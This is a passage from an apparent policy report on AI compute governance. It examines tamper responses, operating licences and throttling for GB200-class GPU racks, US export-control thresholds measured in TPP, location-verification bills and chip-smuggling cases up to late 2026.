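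A tamper-responsive rack would try to disable the accelerators first. The mildest response is to erase the attestation keys, which would leave the rack unable to attest but still able to compute. Designers could also encrypt firmware that the accelerators need, so that they would stop working if the key were lost. Petrie and Aarne warn that a determined attacker would need to obtain that firmware only once, perhaps from one employee of the manufacturer, to unlock every device.

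Permanently damaging the chip would be more reliable. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that send a destructive voltage through the chip, tiny one-time switches spread throughout it that make it unusable when triggered, and a thin reactive layer that burns its surface. The capacitors could be added to existing designs, but the switches would have to be built into the chip from the start. The reactive layer is more experimental.

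False alarms do more harm when the response is harsher. If each rack had one false alarm every ten years, and each alarm permanently disabled the rack's accelerators, the 556-rack site would lose about 4,000 accelerators a year, a tenth of the total. No operator would accept that, so a seal that triggers a destructive response would need a far lower false-alarm rate than one that only prompts an inspection. The radio experiments show that it is hard to reduce false alarms without missing real intrusions.

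A regulator could put a tamper-evident seal on the rack and a tamper response on each chip. A false alarm on the rack would then lead to an inspection, while a false alarm on a chip would destroy a single accelerator. Someone who cut open the cabinet would still have to defeat 72 separate protections. But the chip-level protection would have to fit each accelerator and its cooling, which would give up much of the speed that made a rack-sized enclosure attractive.

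## How would an operating licence attach to a rack, and how much computing would it cover?

A broken seal shows that someone has opened a rack, but the accelerators inside still work. With an operating licence, the hardware would stop or slow down once the licence expired.

Much of the thinking about such licences goes back to a 2024 RAND paper by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department had asked for hardware features that could limit the training of large AI models on exported chips, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). The RAND paper examined two such features, which it called offline licensing and Fixed Set.

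### Offline licensing and Fixed Set

With offline licensing, a chip needs a renewable permission to run at full speed. The chip checks the permission itself, without needing a live connection to the issuer. O'Gara and colleagues divide the mechanism into a licence, a meter and a throttling action. The licence is a signed file that permits a certain amount of work. The meter tracks that work, which could be measured in running time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory. The throttling action slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out.

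In RAND's version, a GPU without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance, according to Ansari. A GB200 rack running at 1% would do less work than one of its 72 GPUs does normally. RAND compared the idea to Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme in which customers pay to unlock features of a processor they already have.

Fixed Set lets chips exchange data at full speed only within a group authorised in advance, and slowly with anything else. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chips also test for unauthorised changes, such as an extra chip in the group, and shut down if they find one. The resulting machine is useful for small and medium-sized jobs but hard to combine with others into a large training cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents this kind of limit as a more targeted alternative to refusing to sell the chips.

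### How far a rack resembles a Fixed Set

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 already looks a lot like a Fixed Set. Its 72 GPUs use every port on the NVLink switch chips, leaving none for a 73rd, and data moves 18 times faster inside the rack than outside it.

A Fixed Set restricts outside traffic, but the NVL72 has no such restriction. Each GPU has a 50-gigabyte-a-second InfiniBand port so that customers can join racks together. Ansari notes that NVLink already connects a group of GPUs at high speed but that nobody has built a restriction on outside traffic around that group, and rates chip-level versions as speculative. A rack's set of GPUs isn't fixed either, because the owner can replace trays.

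Ansari traces one proposed limit on outside traffic, 1 gigabyte a second, to the Commerce Department's request. The limit's effect depends heavily on whether it applies to each GPU or to the whole rack. Suppose several racks train a model with 100 billion parameters, and each step takes ten seconds of computing. After each step, every rack has to send out an update of two bytes per parameter, or 200 gigabytes.

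| Outside limit | Bandwidth per rack | Time to send the update | Effect on the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (today's ports) | 3,600 GB/s | 0.06 seconds | Under 1% longer |
| 1 GB/s per GPU | 72 GB/s | 2.8 seconds | 28% longer |
| 1 GB/s per rack | 1 GB/s | 200 seconds | 21 times as long |

A per-GPU limit would barely inconvenience a developer with several racks. Some newer training methods could make even the seemingly prohibitive per-rack limit manageable, because they exchange updates far less often. If the racks exchanged updates once every 500 steps, the 200 seconds would add only 4% to the length of the run, although the model might learn somewhat less from each step. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) doubts the long-term value of such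 limits for this reason.

O'Gara and colleagues also point out that an attacker wouldn't have to tamper with every chip, because a few compromised devices could carry the averaged updates between groups.

A rack limited to 1 gigabyte a second would still run finished models well. Loading a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take half an hour, and the text that users send and receive needs very little bandwidth. So the limit is much better suited to restricting large training runs than to restricting the use of finished models.

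O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap, which would probably suit racks better than a fixed set. Each chip checks the identity of the chips it communicates with and enforces a maximum number of them, which a regulator can raise or lower. Replacing a tray would then not break the set, and a regulator could allow, say, nine racks to work together at full speed.

### A rack licence from issue to expiry

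The most detailed licence design for existing hardware covers one chip at a time. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, proposes a small signed file that allows a particular chip to run for a set number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace its circuits. Combined with an attested manifest, the signed list of a rack's devices, the same approach could extend to a rack:

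1. The owner applies for a licence. The issuer challenges the rack, receives a combined report from its devices and compares the report with the manifest.
2. The issuer writes the terms. These include a fingerprint of the manifest, the identifiers of the 72 GPUs, a licence number, an expiry date and an allowance of clock cycles for each GPU. The issuer then signs the file with its private key.
3. The owner loads the file onto the rack. Each GPU verifies the signature, finds its own identifier in the list and confirms that the licence number is higher than any it has accepted before. It also confirms that it is still connected to the switches in the manifest.
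4. Each GPU permanently records the licence number, then subtracts clock cycles from its allowance as it works.
5. Before the allowance runs out, the rack attests again and reports how much it has used. If the issuer is satisfied, it signs the next licence.
6. To revoke the rack's permission, the issuer declines to renew it. The GPUs stop or slow down when the current licence ends.

The signature, identifier and licence-number checks come from Petrie's design. They stop an owner from forging a licence, sharing one among many chips or reusing one. The file would be small, since 72 identifiers of 64 bits each take up 576 bytes.

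The added connection check ties the licence to a rack. Without it, the file would amount to 72 separate chip licences, and the owner could move the GPUs to other machines and use them there until their allowances ran out. But the check depends on signed proof of the NVLink connections, which no vendor has shown for a whole rack.

Revoking a licence means letting it expire, because a stop command is easy to block. Petrie (2025) notes that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in unknown locations that their owner has physically shielded. An owner who blocks all messages also blocks the renewal, so the licence still expires.

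### Expiry by time or by work

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A modern GPU runs at roughly two billion cycles a second, so the licence would last just under six days.

If a licence is limited by clock cycles rather than by date, the chip can count them without a trusted clock. But an unused licence never expires, so an owner could save several to use after the issuer stops renewing. Petrie suggests that the issuer make the owner prove through attestation that old licences have been used before issuing more. An expiry date would also prevent hoarding, but the rack would need a clock that the owner couldn't turn back, even with the power off.

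Short licences let the issuer stop a rack sooner, but a GPU may not have room to record many of them. Petrie suggests recording each used licence in the kind of one-way memory that stops a chip from going back to old firmware. He estimates that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used one bit, a GPU with 100 spare bits and a three-year life could accept a new licence only about every 11 days.

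Long licences have a different problem, because in Petrie's basic design a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current allowance. If a technician switched off a rack on the tenth day of a 90-day licence, the other 80 days would be gone. The issuer would have to replace them, and the operator of a large site would presumably request replacements constantly.

### Where to put the check

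Designers could enforce a licence at several places in the rack, and these places differ most in what happens when the owner removes or replaces the part that checks the licence.

| Enforcement point | What it could stop | If the owner removes or replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware | All computing on the GPU | The GPU won't start without firmware signed by its maker |
| NVLink switches or fabric manager | Fast communication between GPUs | The GPUs still compute, and can communicate over the slower network |
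| Management controller | Power and start-up for a tray | The GPUs should work on a board with a different controller |

A licence check in GPU firmware is the strongest control available without new chips. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version about six, and said that chips already sold could receive it as an update. Secure boot prevents the owner from deleting the check, and rollback protection can prevent them from reinstalling older firmware that lacks it. But one flawed firmware release could defeat the scheme on every chip that still accepts that release.

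Someone would also have to make owners install the update. Petrie suggests that governments could require it by law. Failing that, owners might have to install it to keep their warranty or the BIS's "presumption of approval" for future chip purchases. Manufacturers could install it on new racks at the factory.

A check in the switches would stop much less. The NMX-Controller is ordinary software that the operator administers, so a check there would be easy to remove. A check in the switch chips' signed firmware would be harder to remove, but even shutting down NVLink completely would leave 18 working computers with four GPUs each. They could still exchange data over InfiniBand, though much more slowly. Switch enforcement would also restrict traffic inside the group, while a Fixed Set is supposed to keep that traffic fast and slow down all traffic leaving the group. The limit on outgoing traffic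 would have to be in the GPUs or the network cards.

The management controller has more direct power over a tray because it can prevent the tray from starting. This might be enough for a cloud company that wants to keep its support contract. It wouldn't do much against someone who had stolen the GPUs, since nothing inside the GPUs would depend on the licence. A seal around each tray would make the controller harder to bypass.

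A later hardware design, from Petrie (2025), would move the check deeper into the chip by spreading thousands of small security circuits through the accelerator. Each circuit would control some essential logic and need its own recent authorisation. Ansari estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but the design can't help with racks already in use.

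It seems best for each GPU to verify the issuer's signature on a rack licence, with the rack's other parts used only to deliver the licence file and provide evidence. A central controller that authorised all 72 GPUs would be simpler, but an attacker would then need to replace only that controller.

### Repairs, tenants and resale

When a technician replaces a compute tray, the four new GPUs aren't on the rack's licence. At a replacement rate of 2% a year, the 556-rack site described earlier would have about four such repairs a week, and each would need an amended licence. The issuer could keep the rack working by allowing new GPUs to run for a week while it checked the amendment. An owner who invented a repair would gain the use of four GPUs for that week.

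The licence would address a problem that attestation does not solve: an owner could report four working GPUs as dead and sell them. The buyer would get only the unused part of the GPUs' allowance, and once that ran out, the GPUs would run at 1% speed.

Licensing is harder when a cloud company rents out parts of a rack. Suppose it rents 36 GPUs to each of two customers, and one of them breaks the rules. Ending the rack's licence would punish both. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) makes a similar objection to full shutdowns, which disrupt every workload sharing the system, and proposes gradual throttling instead. Because the rack licence lists GPUs individually, the issuer could renew it for only 36 of them. But the issuer would need the cloud company's records to know which 36, and the company can move a customer to different GPUs in seconds.

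A customer could also rent eight GPUs in each of 90 racks. Those 720 GPUs would equal ten full racks, yet the customer would never own a rack or apply for a licence. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud providers to track each customer's total chip-hours, which would detect this if the customer used only one provider.

If the owner sold the whole rack, the buyer would need a new licence in its own name. The old licence would keep working until it expired, so a sale without approval might give the buyer up to 90 days of use under a 90-day licence. Requiring a new licence would make theft and smuggling less attractive, but it would also give the issuer a veto over every legitimate sale. A used rack would be worth much less if buyers weren't confident of getting a licence promptly.

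Owners sometimes have legitimate reasons to break up a rack too, such as moving the GPUs from several old racks into smaller servers after a few years. If the licence required each GPU to detect its original switches, the GPUs would stop working once removed from the rack, and the issuer would have to convert the rack licence into individual ones. If the fabric manager alone enforced the licence, the GPUs would work in their new servers indefinitely.

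An owner can also lose contact with the issuer through no fault of its own. Petrie's design can still license a site with no internet connection, because the owner can collect the chips' identifiers, send them by email and load the licences by hand. Cisco already offers a similar, fully manual process for the most secure sites. For customers with more than about 30 disconnected devices, it recommends an on-site licence server, partly because this simplifies the return of faulty units (Cisco, 2020).

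To keep running through an outage at the issuer, a rack would need to store spare licences. Suppose each licence lasts 30 days and the rack keeps one spare. It could then run for 30 to 60 days without contact with the issuer. Any such reserve would delay revocation by the same amount, so a rack whose owner had broken the rules could also run for 30 to 60 days after the issuer decided to stop it.

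### How much one rack can compute

A licence that limits computing needs a way to convert between racks and operations. Nvidia's headline figures for the GB200 are twice the theoretical peak for most training, because they assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, the rack's peak is 720 petaFLOPS (720 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) with 4-bit numbers, 360 petaFLOPS with 8-bit numbers (FP8), and 180 petaFLOPS with the 16-bit format BF16.

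Real training runs also spend time waiting for data. At 40% of the FP8 peak, a GB200 rack that ran for 90 days would perform:

360 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations

The table compares this with two regulatory thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. A US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Vera Rubin row assumes that 8-bit arithmetic runs at half the rack's 4-bit speed, as it does in the GB200.

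| Rack and number format | Operations in 90 days | Racks for 10²⁵ | Racks for 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72, BF16 | 0.56 × 10²⁴ | 18 | 179 |
| GB200 NVL72, FP8 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 9 | 90 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, 8-bit | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 26 |

These numbers are small compared with the size of modern data centres. The 556 Vera Rubin racks at the 100-megawatt site could together perform 10²⁶ operations in about four days.

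A few dozen racks could train some of the most capable models. Anthropic stated in December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. On the assumptions above, 26 Vera Rubin racks, less than 5% of the site, could train such a model in three months. A regulator who wanted to catch frontier training by counting racks would therefore need to monitor groups of a few dozen, and that number falls as racks get faster.

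The number of racks limits how fast an owner can compute, so the total number of operations also depends on how long the racks run. Eight GB200 racks would fall short of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days but reach it in 101. A single rack would take about 2.2 years.

A limit on clock cycles would set a firmer but still loose ceiling. In the same 90 days, a GB200 rack could perform 0.56 × 10²⁴ operations in BF16 at 40% utilisation or 5.6 × 10²⁴ with 4-bit numbers at full speed, and the meter would show nearly the same number of cycles in both cases. Counting operations directly would be more precise, but Petrie prefers cycles partly because all AI chips can already count them.

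Licensing each rack separately also does not stop owners from joining them. Ninety racks with valid licences can train one model over InfiniBand, and each rack's report would look the same as if it were working alone. To limit the size of a training run, the issuer would have to add up the racks an owner controls or include a Fixed Set limit in the licence terms.

Many of the AI uses people might worry about need only one rack. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold seven copies of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, so it can run very large models for many users at once. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further to change its behaviour, also takes little computing. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model on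 a billion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 70 minutes on one GB200 rack. A limit on the number of racks would therefore hardly slow down someone who had stolen a capable model and wanted to remove its safeguards.

### Is a licence a kill switch?

The main objection to operating licences is that whoever issues them can turn off other people's computers. In August 2025, after China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market, the company wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, wrote the statement, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

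Nvidia points out that hospitals, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars all use its GPUs. That is a good argument against putting licences in every GPU, but most of them don't have a 72-GPU rack. A rule for racks would affect them only if they relied on a cloud service that used such racks.

Nvidia also compares kill switches to the Clipper chip, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The Clipper chip was a US government encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in way for officials to read private data. CNAS, which supports research into licensing, agrees that the chip was a bad design but argues that a licence can work without secret access, because the owner knows the terms and can see when the permission will end.

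CNAS's 2024 paper says that offline licensing "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability" and that its authors don't want one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which also favours hardware governance, acknowledges that requiring an unexpired licence for general use makes the licence "effectively a remote off-switch".

Both descriptions can be accurate, depending on how long the licence lasts. If an issuer refused to renew a one-year licence, the owner would have months to appeal, go to court or find another solution. A six-day licence would leave less than a week, which effectively makes it an off switch. The effect also depends on what the hardware can still do after the licence expires. The flexHEG paper suggests always allowing a basic set of safe actions, which might let a cloud company keep serving existing models but not train new ones. The hardware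 would need a reliable way to distinguish serving from training. RAND's fallback to 1% speed would stop nearly everything.

Foreign governments also have reason to object because, if an American agency issued the licences, the United States could threaten to shut down their data centres during a trade dispute. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement and rates remote disablement as politically speculative because of it. The usual answer is to share control among several signers. This would also help against key theft, since anyone who obtained a sole issuer's key could issue licences for every rack in the world.

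The number of required signatures involves a trade-off, shown here for three signers:

| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs to forge a licence | Signers who can block a renewal by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 1 | All three together |
| Two of three | 2 | Any two together |
| All three | 3 | Any one alone |

Petrie suggests requiring agreement from something like two-thirds of the approved regulators. The flexHEG paper describes a version in which a licence from any one of several governments is enough. A country that feared being cut off would prefer that version, since one friendly government could keep its racks running. That version would be a poor choice for a treaty meant to restrict dangerous training, because any one government could also exempt its allies.

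An attacker might not need a key to shut down racks. Taking the issuer's servers offline for long enough would stop every rack that ran out of stored licences, so the licensing system would itself become critical infrastructure.

Nvidia already has part of the power it objects to. It holds the key that signs GPU firmware, so it could write a version that stopped a GPU from working, and the GPU would accept it as genuine. Owners are protected today because they decide whether to install an update. With an expiring licence, the rack would stop running if the owner did nothing.

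## Do export rules count racks, and are racks harder to smuggle than chips?

No rack on sale today needs an operating licence, but a company often needs a US export licence to ship one abroad. The export rules set a performance threshold for individual chips, not racks, and also cover any computer containing a chip that meets it. Where the rules limit quantities, the limit applies to the chips' total performance, so 72 GPUs count the same in one rack as in separate boxes.

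### How the rules measure a chip

The measure is called total processing performance, or TPP. It combines the number of operations a chip can perform with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length

Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter, less precise numbers. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts. Exporters have to use figures without sparsity.

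Nvidia's specifications for the GB200 lead to the same score in three formats:

| Number format | Trillions of operations per second, one GPU | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2,500 | 16 | 40,000 |
| FP8 | 5,000 | 8 | 40,000 |
| 4-bit | 10,000 | 4 | 40,000 |

A GB200 board has two GPUs with a TPP of 40,000 each, so its TPP is 80,000. A compute tray has a TPP of 160,000, and a full rack of 72 GPUs has a TPP of 2,880,000.

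The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sets out the two relevant categories. Category 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is roughly TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. One Blackwell GPU has more than eight times the TPP needed to qualify. Category 4A090.a covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain at least one such chip.

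A GB200 rack therefore needs the same kind of permission as one of its trays, because either falls under 4A090.a if it contains even one of the GPUs. If the owner removed all 72 GPUs from the rack, the cabinet and its switch trays would probably fall outside the category, although other export controls might apply.

The number of GPUs matters when an exporter fills in the application. The regulations, as shown on CustomsMobile in August 2026, required the exporter to state each item's total TPP, calculated by adding up the TPP of the chips inside. For a GB200 rack, the total would be 2,880,000.

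Limiting exports by TPP works better than counting racks because it accounts for faster hardware. On the figures given earlier, a Vera Rubin NVL72 has a TPP of about 10.1 million and an AMD Helios rack up to 11.6 million. A quota of 100 racks would have allowed three and a half times as much computing with Vera Rubin as with the GB200, while a TPP quota would have allowed the same amount with either.

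TPP doesn't measure the fast internal network that makes a rack more useful than 18 separate computers. The first version of category 3A090, from October 2022, applied only to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia then made versions of its chips with slower links for China. BIS dropped the bandwidth test a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023). That closed the loophole, but it also removed the part of the definition that came closest to describing a scale-up domain.

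### The Diffusion Rule's caps, in racks

In January 2025, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world. Buyers in 18 close partners of the United States, such as Japan and Britain, could generally have avoided the licence by certifying that they would follow certain conditions. The rule left the strict controls on China and other arms-embargoed countries unchanged. It would also have capped how many chips some countries could receive, mainly those in neither group.

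A buyer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or nine whole GB200 racks, without a licence if the exporter shipped directly to the buyer and not through a distributor. Larger orders would have needed a licence and counted towards a national allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. A company that met BIS's security requirements could have become a "validated end user" and received much more, under a separate allocation that grew over time.

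| Threshold | TPP | GB200 NVL72 racks | Vera Rubin NVL72 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shipments that needed no separate notice | 3.2 million | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Licence-free orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Orders from close partners that triggered a report | 253 million | 88 | 25 |
| Default national allocation, 2025–27 | 790 million | 274 | 78 |
| Validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 220 | 63 |
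| Validated company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 1,758 | 502 |

BIS chose the validated companies' allocations to keep their clusters about a year behind what it thought the most advanced models would need. The 100-megawatt site described earlier, with 556 Vera Rubin racks, has about 5.6 billion TPP and would have exceeded even the largest allocation, the 2027 limit, on its own.

Under the Diffusion Rule, chips no longer counted towards an allocation after loss, damage, failure, relocation or resale. This is reasonable for an honest operator, but it would have given a dishonest one another reason to report working GPUs as failed, since each false report would have freed allocation for a new purchase.

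The caps never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS removed most of the rule from the regulations only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The law in December 2026

That November rule took effect on the 19th. Part of it is a traditional export control, which requires a licence to send particular goods to particular places. It restored licence requirements for several groups of countries that the United States considers sensitive, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass hardware on. Companies with US headquarters are largely exempt in those five countries, but exporters have to report the transactions.

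A separate rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that the hardware will help a data centre anywhere provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

For a GB200 site, 12 million TPP is exactly 300 GPUs, so four full racks stay below the threshold and a fifth exceeds it. One Vera Rubin or Helios rack stays below it, and two exceed it. The threshold is thus only slightly higher than the capacity of one current rack, though BIS may not have had racks in mind. It applies to the computing available to the covered companies, so a site with 556 Vera Rubin racks could apparently rent one to a Chinese company without triggering this requirement.

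The threshold covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources and work as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to covered customers from the rest. The rule also applies when someone changes how the hardware is used or transfers it within a country, even if the original export was legal. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

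Other export rules depend on who the buyer is. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips, or computers containing them, to a company headquartered in China, even if the delivery address is in another country. This makes it harder for a Chinese cloud company to buy racks openly through a foreign subsidiary.

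Some export rules still limit quantity. In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on licences for certain chips going to China, including the H200, an Nvidia accelerator older than Blackwell. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists a cap among the conditions. The exported chips' total TPP may not exceed half the total that customers in the United States receive for domestic use, regardless of the number of racks. The exporter also has to describe how the buyer will prevent banned users from gaining remote access.

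### Location checks as a legal duty

Congress has considered requiring hardware features that help enforce export rules. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification on advanced chip products before export. The Senate bill text gives the department 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement.

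The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 revision, covers both 3A090 chips and 4A090 computers. One method it would accept for checking a device's location is a "ping" from a trusted server at a known location. The server measures how long the device takes to reply, which puts an upper limit on the distance between them.

Under that definition, a GB200 rack and each of its GPUs would be covered products. The reliability of the location check would depend heavily on which of them answered the ping. A single locating device in the cabinet would be cheap, but it would keep reporting the correct address after someone removed the compute trays. If each GPU had to answer with its own key, the check would still work after someone took the rack apart.

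In mid-2026, Huizenga proposed a more cautious approach in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, apparently an addition to the annual defence bill. The Commerce Department would first consult other departments and the public, assess which security mechanisms could work, and report to Congress. That would leave time to decide whether the duty should apply to the chip, the board or the finished machine.

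The main technical objection to a mandatory location feature is that it gives attackers one more thing to exploit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that it could compromise the systems that depend on the chips, including those of US allies. This objection is weaker for a feature that only signs a reply than for one that can also change the chip's settings, because an attacker could do less with it.

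Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026, when Congress was still considering more chip controls, some of them in the defence bill. Nvidia requires overseas neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, but they have no legal duty to do so.

| Rule or proposal | Status | What triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Category 3A090 | In force | A chip above the performance threshold |
| Category 4A090 | In force | A product containing at least one such chip |
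| Headquarters rule of 2023 | In force | A chip or product going to a covered company |
| Diffusion Rule caps | Repealed | The total TPP of chips and products going to a buyer or country |
| Remote-access rule of November 2026 | In force | Hardware for a facility that provides over 12 million TPP to covered companies |
| Chip Security Act | Bill | A chip, or a product containing one, before export |
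| Huizenga's amendment | Proposal | None at first; the government studies security for chip products |

### Is a rack too big to smuggle?

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taiwan that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. He said that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, too much to carry off in a backpack, and that such systems were easy to track.

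By December 2026, Jensen Huang's position had changed. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the Senate Banking Committee, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. This was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

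"Computers" could mean anything from a small server to a full rack, so the testimony doesn't settle whether racks are harder to smuggle. Criminal cases give more detail about the form of the hardware:

- **Loose chips.** In November 2025, US prosecutors charged four people over a scheme to send Nvidia GPUs to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They alleged that the group had exported 400 A100s, an older accelerator, and had tried to export 50 H200s.
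- **Servers.** The same indictment described an attempt to export ten HPE supercomputers containing H100s. In a separate case in February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia. The government said the servers might contain Nvidia chips, and the case involved about $390 million.
- **Whole racks.** Neither case establishes that anyone smuggled a complete 72-GPU rack.

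The absence of racks from these cases is only weak evidence that they are harder to smuggle. GB200 racks began shipping in large numbers in 2025, and investigations can take years to lead to charges. Successful smuggling also tends to stay out of court records.

A rack's weight prevents some smuggling, since a traveller can hide a few GPUs in a suitcase but not a 1.36-tonne GB200 rack. Weight does much less to stop a company that uses freight and false paperwork, because the rack isn't much heavier per GPU than servers that are shipped by the pallet. It weighs about 19 kilograms per GPU, compared with about 16 for Nvidia's DGX H100, an older eight-GPU server that weighs about 130 kilograms.

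A smuggler would also need fewer successful shipments, because a single GB200 rack has more computing power, as export rules measure it, than all 400 A100s in the US indictment. The rack has a TPP of 2.88 million, while the A100s, at about 5,000 each, total about two million.

Size also matters less when the first delivery is legal. At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, listed smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as ways around the rules (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). An intermediary can order racks for a real data centre, take legal delivery and send them elsewhere a few months later. Remote access doesn't require anyone to move the rack.

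### What a rack adds to tracing

Racks may have an advantage because they leave more records. A rack has a serial number, and the GPUs inside have their own identifiers. If the seller recorded which GPUs were in which rack, investigators who found one GPU in the wrong country could identify its rack, the buyer, and 71 other GPUs whose locations should be checked. They could trace a GPU sold on its own only to its last recorded buyer.

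The rack's serial number is the least useful identifier on such a list, because it can change when a technician swaps a component. The GPU identifiers are much more useful if investigators can get the GPU to sign them. But an owner can keep a GPU hidden by never connecting it to anyone else's verifier.

More people witness the installation of a rack than of chips, because a GB200 rack's power and cooling needs mean that specialists usually have to prepare the building and connect the machine. A supplier could refuse to commission a rack anywhere but the address on the export paperwork. It could also ask for photographs of the pipes and power feed before shipping, since a buyer who has ordered 50 racks but has nowhere to cool them probably plans to send them elsewhere.

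This works best against buyers who need help installing the racks. A large Chinese cloud company already has engineers who can build liquid-cooled data centres, and the cabinet follows an open standard. The need for liquid cooling rules out some destinations, but many of the sites a government would worry about most could still use the racks.

Service contracts extend the record beyond delivery. If 1% of GPUs fail each year, the illustrative rate used earlier, about half of all 72-GPU racks would need a GPU repair within a year. The owner of a diverted rack would have to request parts under a false address, buy them from another smuggler or do without them. Doing without would be hardest if a switch tray failed.

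An owner with several diverted racks could use one for spare parts, though. Setting aside one rack out of ten would provide 18 replacement compute trays and nine switch trays, enough to last a long time. Losing official support would therefore reduce the owner's computing capacity by around 10%, but would be unlikely to stop them from running the other racks. It would hurt someone with a single rack much more.

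These records are useful only if somebody checks them. Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain for the smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). That is plausible when a rack passes from a chip designer to a manufacturer, a reseller and a cloud company, each with its own records. But a rack sold as one machine should be easier to follow through that chain than 72 GPUs sold separately.

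A serial number is of little use if the buyer can refuse to let anyone read it. Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore, blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the US Justice Department is also investigating. A supplier could make future deliveries, spare parts and warranty cover depend on the buyer allowing inspections.

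### Trays sold separately

A compute tray is much easier to move and hide than a rack. Trays sold separately would still need an export licence under category 4A090.a, but most of the practical advantages just described would be lost, because someone could remove a tray from a building without a crane, plumbing work or a visit from the manufacturer.

Trays would naturally be sold separately as spare parts, since an operator with hundreds of racks has good reason to keep some in stock. Eighteen compute trays, nine switch trays and a compatible cabinet are most of what someone needs to build another rack. The compute trays would add 2.88 million to the buyer's total TPP, but the switch trays would add nothing if they contain no chips that meet the 3A090.a threshold. A regulator who wanted to know how many 72-GPU domains a buyer could assemble would need to track the switch trays as well.

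Sellers could limit the problem by supplying a replacement tray only when the buyer returned the old one, except for a small reserve of spares. They could also record which rack each tray was for. The rack's size would then still help, because the number of spares a buyer ordered should be related to the number of racks installed.

### Racks rented from abroad

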